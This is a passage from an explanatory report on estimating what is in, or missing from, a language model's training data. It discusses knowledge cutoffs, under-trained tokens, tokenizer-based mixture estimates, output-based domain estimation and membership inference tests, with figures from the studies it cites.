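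But the date of the first break may not be reliable. Of the 35 models in the original study, 12 had their first or only break in February 2023, and they came from nine developers, who are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder, or the events more obscure. Most models also dip in August 2021, years before their data ends, so difficulty does vary. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro show no drop in early 2023, which suggests that the answers were available to developers and that weaker models failed to learn or recall them. An investigator could correct for difficulty by comparing each month's score with that of a model whose corpus clearly extends later.

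Refusals also complicate the result, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its corpus covered them. Sonnet 4 declined 29 percent of questions before its first break, 47 percent between the breaks and 95 percent after the second. Just over half of the benchmark's questions also come from two British news outlets, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, so a model's cutoff for news in French or Breton could be quite different.

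### Why the last months look thin

People go on writing about an event for years, in retrospectives, court reports, encyclopedias and passing mentions, so a corpus that ends today has only the first part of what people will eventually write about last month. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that in OLMo 2's pretraining data, which ran to 2023, the most common year after the word "In" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second.

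Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an event appears on 1,000 new pages in its first month and 200 in each later month, and that a model needs 3,000 pages to answer reliably. An event takes ten more months to reach 3,000 pages, so the model's knowledge would decline about ten months before the end of the corpus, even though the developer left nothing out. For a larger model that needed only 1,400 pages, the gap would be about two months.

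Real models fit this pattern. Meta reports the same cutoff for the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1, but the smaller model's only break is in March 2023, while the larger one's last break is in September. Size matters much less when the measure is perplexity on versions of Wikipedia. With that method, Cheng and colleagues found the same date for small and large models in a family.

Newer models differ in how suddenly their knowledge ends. OpenAI reports a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5, but the model's score fell from 1.46 for June to 0.91 for July, 0.51 for September and 0.03 for December. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 1.57 for November 2024, then 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January 2025, the cutoff month Google reports. Thin coverage of recent months would produce a gradual decline like GPT-5's, but so would collecting different sources up to different dates.

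A model can even have different effective cutoffs for the headline and the details of a single event. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and replaced its 10,035 wards, the smallest administrative units, with 3,321. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models about the change. Four, including Claude Haiku 5.5, could name the new province for 68 to 84 percent of old wards in merged provinces, but could name the new ward for at most 4 percent of renamed wards. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, concludes that the gap between what a model saw and what it reliably recalls matters as much as the cutoff.

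### Knowledge that only seems to end

A model can also answer as if an event had never happened even though it learned about the event in training. Researchers produce this effect deliberately to test forecasts on past events. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, prompted three models to answer as if their cutoff were earlier. The prompts worked on about 82.5 percent of direct questions about later facts, but on only 19.2 percent of questions where a later event affected the answer indirectly. For instance, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them came later. Models that reason before answering did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71 percent, compared with about 14 percent for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

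In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly, to make sure it knew about them. They then gave the model a cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The model denied it 72 percent of the time, and 89.5 percent of the time when it first had to restate its cutoff and recall a relevant dated fact.

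So a sentence in a prompt can make a model appear to have a cutoff that its corpus doesn't have. An investigator who suspects this could ask about an event's consequences as well as the event itself, since models suppress knowledge of the consequences less reliably, at least when they answer without reasoning first.

The same thing can happen without any instruction. In Phan and Nguyen's study, at least 20 of the 67 models knew about the Vietnamese reform, since they usually named the right new province when the question mentioned it. But when asked plainly which province an old address was in, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11 percent of the time, and mostly gave the old one. Asking only the plain question would have placed their cutoffs before July 2025. Newer models also did this, though Claude Opus 5.5 did better than most, giving only the new province 52 percent of the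 time.

When the question included a date after the reform but didn't mention any change, most of these models switched to the new map, and six answered every question correctly. Giving a date is also safer than naming the event, because naming it can help a model guess. MiniMax-M3, which otherwise showed no sign of knowing about the reform, went from 0 to 43 percent correct when the question mentioned it, probably by guessing a plausible neighbouring province. With only a date, it stayed at 8 percent or below.

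### Search tools and hidden dates

A search tool can hide a cutoff. Phan and Nguyen tested seven small models that didn't know about the reform. Without help, the models answered about a third of the questions correctly, many of which concerned places that had not changed. When given a passage written after the reform, they answered 71 to 98 percent of a sample correctly. Anyone measuring a cutoff should therefore turn search off or run downloaded weights. The release date of downloaded weights also sets a firm upper limit on the cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues note that this limit is less reliable for models that only the developer hosts.

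Even without search, the software around a model may supply information that the investigator can't see. Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, normally receives its cutoff and today's date in a block of text that the software inserts before the conversation. With that block in place, it gave only the new province for 55 percent of the old addresses. When Phan and Nguyen removed the block, the figure fell to 9 percent, although the model's weights, and so what it had learned from its corpus, had not changed.

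## How far can the make-up of a whole corpus be estimated?

An outsider can estimate the make-up of a corpus from the model's vocabulary, its internal activity and the text it writes. These estimates are often accurate to within several percentage points for the largest parts, such as web pages and code. Estimates of small parts are much worse and can be wrong by a factor of more than 100. This is a serious weakness when looking for gaps, because a gap is a very small part of the corpus.

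### Why some tokens go unused

A developer fixes a model's vocabulary before pretraining, usually with a smaller collection of text than the corpus. Nearly all current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds the vocabulary in four steps:

1. Split the text into words, and the words into bytes (an English letter is one byte). The bytes are the first tokens.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
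3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs. If "th" and "e" are the most frequent pair, "the" becomes a token.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary is large enough, often at 50,000 to 250,000 tokens.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, then applies the same merges in the same order to any new text.

A long token therefore shows that a string was common in the tokenizer's data. It may be rare in the corpus if the developer took the corpus and the tokenizer's data from different sources, or filtered the corpus afterwards. Even one document can create a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to single files in its public tokenizer data. One file listed solutions to a word game by dialect, which gave the model a token for "Ostschwizertütsch", a word relating to Swiss German.

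A model learns almost nothing about a token that hardly ever appears in pretraining. Many people call these glitch tokens because they can make a model produce garbled or irrelevant text, while Land and Bartolo call them under-trained tokens.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Every token has an input embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when the token appears in its input. It also has an output embedding, which the model uses to calculate the probability of writing that token. An unused token leaves traces in both:

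- Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. If a token never appears, nothing counteracts the shrinking, and its input embedding approaches zero.
- When a token is never the correct next token, every training step pushes its output embedding in roughly the same direction. Unused tokens therefore end up with similar output embeddings.

For most models, Land and Bartolo simply measured the length of each input embedding. Some models use the same embedding for input and output, and for these they measured

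distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) ÷ (|*e*| × |*u*|)

where *e* is the token's embedding and *u* is the average embedding of tokens that certainly went unused. A distance of 0 means that the two point in the same direction.

They then tested the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that lead a model to repeat almost any normal token. They counted a suspected token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent on every prompt.

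Land and Bartolo checked their measures against the training data of an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, using token counts that Ai2 supplied. The measures correlated strongly with how often each token had appeared, across ten orders of magnitude. So the embeddings contain information about the frequency of common tokens as well as unused ones. Testing only the top 2 percent of tokens found about 92 percent of those that a test of the whole vocabulary confirmed.

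The open models OLMo, Pythia and GPT-NeoX share a tokenizer built from the Pile. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were also trained on the Pile, but OLMo was trained on Dolma. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and 14 in Pythia, but 178 in OLMo. They think the low counts are probably due partly to the match between tokenizer and corpus. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on the Pile, fits the same pattern, with 200 confirmed under-trained tokens compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2.

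An under-trained token can point to text that was in the tokenizer's data but largely missing from the corpus, but it can also have other causes. For example, BPE keeps the intermediate steps of its merges, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full name appears, so the fragment stays untrained no matter how common the name is. The number of confirmed under-trained tokens also differs between models of the same family, with 3,161 in the Gemma model with 2 billion weights and 800 in the version with 7 billion.

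The measures also depend on training settings that developers don't always publish. For instance, Ai2 applied no weight decay to the first version of OLMo, so the lengths of its input embeddings don't identify unused tokens. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used embeddings from OpenAI's open-weight model to argue that GPT-5 had trained on phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that an embedding's length depends on many factors, and that the embeddings of unused tokens shrink only under certain kinds of weight decay.

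Someone without the weights can still ask a model to repeat a suspicious token. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many tokens that Land and Bartolo had found in open models with a related vocabulary. But the test requires a list of candidate tokens, which is usually available only if the developer has published the tokenizer.

### Spam in the vocabulary

GPT-4o's vocabulary has more than 1,600 tokens of at least three Chinese characters. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a panel of experts classed 46.6 percent of them as pornography, gambling advertisements or similar junk. GPT-4's older vocabulary has no such tokens. When asked, GPT-4o could repeat 96 percent of normal Chinese tokens but only 54 percent of the junk tokens.

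It isn't clear why GPT-4o has so much trouble with them. OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from unfiltered pages and then removed the spam before pretraining, in which case the failures would come from a deliberate gap in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam stayed in the pretraining data, and that the model lost the ability to handle it because later training didn't include it. Both explanations fit the failures, and nobody outside OpenAI can search the corpus to decide between them.

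Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam there was. BPE numbers its tokens in the order it creates them, so a lower number usually means a more common token. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.725 between a GPT-2 token's number and its frequency in OpenWebText, a public web corpus. Many known glitch tokens never occur in OpenWebText. Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on public corpora, fitted a range of frequencies to each token number, and applied the result to GPT-4o. They concluded that pages related to one Japanese performer may make up about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

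The share of junk in the vocabulary is a poor guide to the share of junk in the text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only 2 to 3 percent of the Chinese content in mC4, a public web corpus, is polluted. Spam repeats the same phrases exactly (one news page in mC4 contained a single gambling phrase 67 times), and BPE builds tokens from strings that recur often. A vocabulary full of spam therefore doesn't mean the corpus had little good Chinese.

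Text that is too common in a corpus may also leave traces in the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes groups of ethically concerning words that stand out in the output weights of a small Qwen model, and interprets them as a sign that such text was over-represented in the training data.

### Language shares from the order of merges

The order of the merges contains more information than the tokens themselves. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) use it to estimate how much of a tokenizer's data came from each language or type of text. At every step, the merged pair must have been the most frequent pair in the whole mixture. So for every other pair at that step,

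Σ *α* × *c*(merged pair) ≥ Σ *α* × *c*(other pair)

The sums run over the categories of text, *α* is a category's share of the data, and *c* is how often the pair occurs in a sample from that category. Hayase and colleagues get *c* by applying the tokenizer's merges to their own samples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tokenizer's data contained only code and English, and that its first merge joined a semicolon to the line break after it. This pair must have been at least as common as "t" followed by "h". Out of every 1,000 pairs, code has 20 semicolons followed by a line break and 5 of "th", while English has no semicolons followed by a line break and 30 of "th". If the share of code is *α*, then 20*α* ≥ 5*α* + 30(1 − *α*), so code makes up at least two-thirds of the data.

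A later merge might put "an" ahead of a pair of brackets. If the English sample has 18 of "an" and no bracket pairs, while the code sample has 2 of "an" and 8 bracket pairs, then 18(1 − *α*) + 2*α* ≥ 8*α*, so code's share, *α*, is at most 75 percent. Thousands of merges can narrow the range much further. Because the samples never match the tokenizer's data exactly, some of these inequalities will contradict each other, and the program finds the shares that violate them least.

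The method is most accurate when the samples come from the same source as the tokenizer's data. The typical error was then about 0.015 percentage points for known mixtures of 10 languages, and about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. When Hayase and colleagues trained the tokenizers on web pages but took their language samples from Wikipedia, the typical error for 10 languages rose to about 1.7 points. Outsiders rarely have samples from the right source, so they should expect errors closer to 1.7 points. An error that large matters little for English but makes the estimate useless for a language with a share of 0.01 percent.

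The method estimates that 39 percent of the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 3 percent for GPT-3.5's, and that about 63 percent of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code. A tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's corpus. Meta reported that books made up 4.5 percent of LLaMA's training data, but the estimate from its tokenizer is 23 percent. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture with more books. The method may also overestimate books, since its estimates range from 7 to 26 percent across all the tokenizers they studied, including GPT-2's, whose developers had not deliberately included any.

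Developers also reuse tokenizers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes the pretraining data in little more than a sentence, but it states that the tokenizer extends the one for GPT-4o. The tokenizer's merges can therefore reveal little about text that OpenAI collected after it built the GPT-4o tokenizer. Developers could also stop publishing merges. *Train It and Forget It* notes that the merge list can expose information about training data, and studies ways to tokenize text without the list.

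The teacher in Brittany could try something simpler, such as pasting a Breton page into a public tokenizer and counting the tokens. If Breton words split into many short pieces, the tokenizer's training data probably contained little Breton. This is a crude measure, and even the more careful version that Hayase and colleagues tested on mixtures of 112 languages had about half the squared error of random guessing.

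### Estimating how often a term appeared

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimate the frequency of whole terms, such as the names of people and books, from how a model processes facts about them. Token counts can't give these frequencies, because most names consist of several tokens that also occur in other words.

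As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called a state, and changes that state layer by layer. After "Miles Davis plays the", the final state determines the next word, which should be "trumpet". The calculation that leads from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" is very complicated. For some kinds of fact, though, a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

*o* ≈ *W* × *s* + *b*

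*s* is the state for the subject (Miles Davis) in a middle layer, and *o* is the final state. *W* is a table of numbers and *b* is a list of numbers, both the same for every musician. If the formula works for most musicians, the model represents the relation between musicians and instruments linearly.

Merullo and colleagues estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples of each relation, then checked whether the formula predicted the same word as the full model. They also used the formula to edit the state for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", and measured how often such edits worked.

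They compared the results with counts from the models' public corpora. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo, more than 90 percent of the edits worked once the subjects and answers of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for the 6-billion-weight GPT-J and about 4,000 for the 1-billion-weight OLMo. These thresholds held whether a relation reached them early or late in pretraining.

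Merullo and colleagues then used this relationship in reverse, training a program to predict a term's frequency from how well the formula worked for that term. They fitted the program on one model and its corpus, then tested it on another model and on kinds of fact left out of the fitting. A prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. The table compares this program with one that used word probabilities and accuracy instead, and with always guessing the average frequency.

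| What the program predicts | Tested on | Linear measures | Word probabilities | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the answer | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Frequency of the answer | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and answer together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and answer together | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The linear measures clearly helped when the test model was GPT-J. On OLMo, their advantage for single answers was only 8 points, less than the spread between test runs. Word probabilities were of little or no use for estimating how frequent answers were for OLMo, which is another reason not to treat confidence as a measure of coverage.

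To find out whether a corpus stated a particular fact, an investigator needs to know how often the subject and answer, such as the Breton novel and its year, appear together. But predictions of this count improve the least on guessing the average. Merullo and colleagues think it is probably too difficult to predict from the information they had.

Some individual predictions were good. The program estimated that Will Smith's mother, Caroline Bright, appeared 59 times in GPT-J's corpus, and the true figure was 48. But it predicted 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes, about 346 times the true figure of 2,817. An overestimate like this would hide a gap in the corpus, while an underestimate could suggest a gap that doesn't exist. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times, but the program predicted 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and only 131 from the fact that she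 was Prince Harry's.

Even a correct prediction may tell us little, because an estimate of 300 mentions counts as correct if the true number is anywhere from 30 to 3,000. That range includes both facts that most models fail to learn and facts that they know well. Merullo and colleagues also left out terms that appeared once or never, so the results don't show what the program would predict for a missing term.

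A model can also know facts that it doesn't represent linearly. After seeing five examples, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. Yet only 44 percent of the edits worked for this relation. So when the formula fails, the terms may be rare, but the model may still have learned the facts.

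### Estimating the share of each domain

LLMSurgeon, the method of Luo and colleagues, estimates the shares of broad domains, such as code and books, from a model's output in four steps:

1. Choose a list of domains and collect sample documents from each (5,000 in the main tests).
2. Train a classifier, a program that sorts text by domain, and use other labelled documents to measure how often it confuses one domain with another.
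3. Have the model write many texts from neutral prompts, and average the classifier's results.
4. Calculate which true shares would have produced that average, given the classifier's usual mistakes.

The last step uses the equation

*p* = *C*ᵀ × *π*

where *p* contains the observed shares and *π* the true ones. *C* is the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true domain and a column for each label. The ᵀ means that the rows and columns of the table change places.

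For example, suppose a classifier labels 10 percent of code as prose and 20 percent of prose as code:

| True domain | Labelled code | Labelled prose |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 90% | 10% |
| Prose | 20% | 80% |

If the true share of code is *c*, the observed share is 0.9*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*), or 0.2 + 0.7*c*. An observed share of 34 percent means that 20 percent of the text is code. An observed share of 20 percent means that there is no code, because the classifier mislabels 20 percent of prose as code.

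The correction also magnifies errors. In this example, an error of one point in the observed share becomes an error of 1.4 points in the estimate. If the classifier mislabelled 45 percent of each domain, the observed share would be 0.45 + 0.1*c*, and an error of one point would become an error of ten points. The method therefore works only if the domains are easy to tell apart.

Luo and colleagues tested it on models with published data mixtures. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the true and estimated shares, which is 1 − ½ Σ |true − estimated|.

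| Number of domains | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | OLMo 1B, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 65B | 94–95% |
| 6 | Amber 13B | 79% |
| 17 | GPT-Neo 2.7B, Pythia 2.8B and 12B | 62–66% |
| 87 (programming languages) | StarCoder 15.5B | 30% |

With six domains, this was far better than estimating the mixture by adding up the results of membership tests. That method never reached 50 percent on the same models.

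Accuracy fell when the domains were similar. LLaMA's training data includes both Common Crawl and C4, which is a filtered version of it. When Luo and colleagues treated these as separate domains, accuracy on LLaMA 7B fell from 95 to 42 percent. For StarCoder, the estimates for 87 programming languages had almost no correlation with the true shares. The average error per language was 1.8 percentage points, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the method still screens out irrelevant domains, but the average share of a language is only 1.1 percent.

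### Large domains and small ones

The high scores with six domains also seem less impressive when compared with a simple guess. Most corpora consist mainly of web pages, so a guess of "100 percent web" would score 81 percent on OLMo 1B, against LLMSurgeon's 94 percent. On OLMo 2, the same guess would score 95.5 percent, higher than LLMSurgeon's 89 percent. The table shows the true and estimated shares for three generations of the model.

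| Domain | OLMo 1B: true / estimated | OLMo 2: true / estimated | Olmo 3: true / estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 81.1% / 84.0% | 95.5% / 85.0% | 76.9% / 75.4% |
| Code (GitHub) | 13.4% / 12.9% | 2.1% / 7.1% | 7.1% / 12.4% |
| Wikipedia | 0.10% / 2.04% | 0.10% / 2.81% | 0.04% / 8.31% |
| Books | 0.2% / 0.9% | 1.5% / 2.0% | 12.6% / 3.4% |
| Scientific papers | 2.30% / 0.09% | 0.50% / 0.19% | 0.82% / 0.09% |
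| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2.90% / 0.08% | 0.30% / 2.94% | 2.60% / 0.40% |

Luo and colleagues fixed all their settings before they tested Olmo 3, so the score of 86 percent is a fair measure of how well their method works on a new model. The estimate for web text is very close. But anyone who used the smaller estimates to look for gaps would conclude that Olmo 3 had trained on a lot of Wikipedia and almost no scientific papers, when the true share of scientific papers was about 20 times that of Wikipedia.

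One reason may be that a model doesn't write each kind of text as often as it appeared in training. LLMSurgeon estimates the mixture of the model's output and treats it as the mixture of the corpus. Chen and colleagues describe Data Proportion Detection, which tries to model the difference. It assumes a link between a domain's share of the output and the model's average penalty on that domain, and combines this with a formula that predicts the penalty from the training mixture. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind still have significant limits in accuracy and practical use.

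The prompts also change the mixture of the output. When Luo and colleagues replaced the neutral prompts for OLMo 1B with expository ones, accuracy fell from 94 to 23 percent. On Amber, expository prompts were more accurate than neutral ones (92 against 79 percent). Someone studying a closed model has no true shares to compare with, so can't tell which prompts to trust. Luo and colleagues also warn that extensive post-training may distort the output, which is a problem for nearly every commercial assistant.

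LLMSurgeon is more promising for comparing similar models. Luo and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on text that was 5, 10 or 20 percent toxic, and the method's estimates were 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 percent. The estimates ranked the models correctly, which could help an auditor decide which to examine first. But each was 2 to 3 points too high, so an estimate of 3 percent might mean that the corpus contained no toxic text.

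### Reading the mixture from the weights

Published weights may eventually allow better estimates than the text a model generates. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mix of domains used in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It blends the weights from before and after fine-tuning in 15 steps to approximate the path of training. At each step, it measures how strongly sample texts from each domain would push the weights towards their final values. The domains whose texts push hardest probably made up the largest shares of the fine-tuning data.

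In tests with three to ten categories of text, the average error in each category's estimated share was as low as 4.6 percentage points for BERT, a small older model, and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares would give an error of 15.4 points. The method needs the weights from before training, so applying it to pretraining would probably require the random weights that the developer started with.

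Biggs and Soro (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, show that pretraining mixtures also leave a pattern in the weights. They trained 300 models of up to 355 million weights on different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French, then used the pattern in how the models differed to generate new weights for a chosen mixture. Researchers could use a similar collection to test the reverse, by hiding the mixtures and trying to recover them from the weights.

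### Gaps that nobody named

LLMSurgeon's main limit is that the investigator fixes the list of domains in advance. The estimated shares always add up to 100 percent, so the method counts text from any other domain under the listed ones. The six domains are too broad to show whether a corpus contained Breton, and a model that had never trained on Breton could still get a perfect score.

The teacher could add Breton to the list, but it would probably be too rare to measure. Suppose that one in every 100,000 texts the model writes without direction is in Breton. A sample of 10,000 texts would have a 90 percent chance of containing none, and it would then look like a sample from a model with no Breton in its corpus.

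Hayase and colleagues' method also needs a list of categories with samples of each. When they randomly left up to 50 of 112 languages off the list, the estimates for the rest were still much better than guessing. But an investigator would get no estimate for the missing languages and no indication of which ones they were. Merullo and colleagues' program also requires someone to choose a kind of fact and supply examples with the right answers.

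Under-trained tokens are different, because an automatic search of the vocabulary can find strings that nobody thought to look for, such as an obscure username. But the search can find only text that was common enough in the tokenizer's data to get its own token. If the title of the Breton novel was missing from both the corpus and the tokenizer's data, the vocabulary would contain no trace of it.

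## Can membership tests or data attribution show that a document was absent?

Neither method can usually show that a single document was absent. Membership tests miss most documents that a model saw only once, so a negative result is weak evidence of absence. They are more informative about documents that would have appeared many times, and about whole collections. Data attribution scores only documents that the investigator already has, so it can't identify a missing one. If the developer has published the corpus, searching it is the most direct check, but an exact search misses paraphrases and translations.

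### Tests that use token probabilities

Researchers call a text that was in the corpus a member and any other text a non-member. The simplest membership test uses the pretraining penalty, which most papers call the loss. Training lowers the penalty on the texts it uses, so an unusually low average penalty per token suggests that a text is a member.

But some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. A weather report, for example, will have a low penalty, while a Breton novel will have a high one. Some tests correct for this by dividing the penalty by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard program. Reference tests subtract the penalty a second model gives the same text.

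Min-K% averages the log-probability of only the least likely *k* percent of tokens, because an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. Suppose a ten-token sentence from the Breton novel has eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 and two, from the heroine's name, with a probability of 0.01. If training on the sentence raised those two to 0.1, the average negative log-probability would fall only from 1.48 to 1.02 over the whole sentence, but from 4.6 to 2.3 over the two least likely tokens.

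Two later versions also consider the other tokens that the model might have produced:

Min-K%++ score = (log *p* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

Gap-K% score = (log *p* − log *m*) ÷ *σ*

Here *p* is the probability of the actual token and *m* is the probability of the model's most likely token. *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In *Gap-K%*, Kwak and Kim (2026) also average the scores of neighbouring tokens before taking the lowest *k* percent. They reason that training corrects a model most strongly when it gives a high probability to a wrong token, so a confident wrong prediction is evidence against membership.

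### Tests that use only text

Most commercial services don't return the probabilities that these tests need. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimate them from repeated answers with a method called WP-MIA:

1. Give the model the opening words of the text and ask for the next word many times.
2. Estimate the probability of the real next word from the answers, with partial credit for words of similar meaning.
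3. Do this for every word and average the logarithms.
4. Repeat the whole process with seven known non-members in front of the text, and again with seven known members.
5. Calculate (*N* − *M*) ÷ *U*, where *N* and *M* are the averages with non-members and members in front, and *U* is the average with nothing in front.

Members tend to score higher because putting unfamiliar text before them disturbs the model's predictions more than it does for non-members. The AUROC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, was 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.66 for Claude-4.5-Haiku. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of non-members, the test identified 67, 37 and 22 percent of members, respectively.

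Even with only ten answers per word, as in these tests, a 32-word passage takes 960 queries. The method also depends on correctly labeled examples. When Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven texts in each group, the AUROC for a Pythia model fell from 0.85 to 0.49, which is no better than chance. The teacher in Brittany would need seven Breton texts she knew were in the corpus and seven she knew were not. *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs* (Hu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes VeilProbe, a text-only detector that also needs some texts whose membership is known.

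A simpler test hides a surprising word in a passage, such as a minor character's name, and asks the model to fill it in. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, counted a passage as memorised if the model restored at least two such words. With character names, 82 percent of the passages flagged for GPT-4 came from books they treated as memorised, and the test flagged 75 percent of the passages from those books. For Llama 2 70B, it flagged only 30 percent. These were popular books, so the test would probably miss far more passages from an obscure novel.

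| Test | What it measures | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average penalty per token | Token probabilities |
| Reference | Penalty compared with a second model's | Token probabilities from both models |
| Min-K% | Probability of the least likely tokens | Token probabilities |
| Gap-K% | Distance from the model's most likely token | Probabilities of all possible tokens |
| WP-MIA | Word probabilities estimated from answers | Many queries, known members and non-members |
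| Hidden words | How many surprising words the model restores | A few queries per passage |

### Old text against new text

Two studies in 2024 cast doubt on most earlier reports of success. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five membership tests on Pythia models. The members came from the Pile's training set and the non-members from its test set, so both were the same kind of text. No test reached an AUROC of 0.6 in any domain except computer code.

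Membership tests may be unreliable for two reasons. A model trains on an enormous corpus about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Documents left out of training also contain a lot of text that appears elsewhere in the training data. In the Pile's test set, about a third of the seven-word sequences in an average Wikipedia passage also appeared in the training set.

Earlier studies often compared training documents with text written after the model's cutoff. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia, the reference test's AUROC for the largest Pythia model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. In such comparisons, the test may be detecting new names and topics instead of membership.

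Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that used only the texts, without querying a model. On WikiMIA, a benchmark that compares Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2022, their classifier identified 94.7 percent of members at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, compared with 43.2 percent for the best published membership test. Their classifiers also beat the published tests on seven other datasets, including the one that Ravichander and colleagues later used for fiction.

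The same problem affects the newer results. On 128-token WikiMIA passages, Gap-K% has an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the loss test. On the Pile's matched data, with the largest Pythia model, its AUROC is only 0.59 for Wikipedia and 0.52 for web pages. Niu and colleagues' figures for commercial models come from a successor to WikiMIA, so differences in date may partly explain those too.

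### What later work changed

Better data has mostly confirmed that membership tests without a reference model perform poorly. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a copy of a model from partway through training and compared text it had already seen with text it would see later. Because developers shuffle the training data, the two groups differ only by chance. No test did significantly better than guessing on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

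Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, found somewhat more signal in OLMo 2. They matched members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. Of 18 tests, two tied for the best average AUROC, 0.68, and one of these was the old zlib correction. Min-K% averaged 0.66 and Min-K%++ 0.56. The zlib test hardly worked on some kinds of text, but curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, it reached 0.99 with the 32-billion-weight model.

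An approach that takes much more compute does only somewhat better than chance. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on random halves of their data. For any text, they could then compare the typical behavior of models trained on it with that of models trained without it. When the target model had trained on each text once, the AUROC stayed below 0.7. For a model with 44 million weights, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model trained twice on half as much text.

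### What one reading leaves behind

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative controlled experiment on absence in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B with documents inserted into the data. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for type, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. Ai2's original run served as the reference, since it used the same data in the same order except for the passages that the inserted documents replaced.

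Training once on a document the model had never seen raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2 percent on average. In 85 percent of the pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. But the gains varied so much that the main test, which compared each document's probability in the two runs, identified only 3.8 percent of members at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Adjusting for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8 percent. No outsider would have such a good reference model, and tests without one had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.57.

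A document's effect on the model also fades as training continues. Documents that the model saw in the first sixth of this stage had at most 21 percent of their peak effect left by the end. Post-training weakened the effect less, leaving 89 percent of the average effect in place.

Scientific papers that the model never saw still gained 0.042 in log-probability per token in the new run, because the model had trained on similar papers. Inserted papers gained only 0.023 more. A high score for a Breton novel might therefore mean only that the corpus contained other Breton novels.

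### How little a negative result proves

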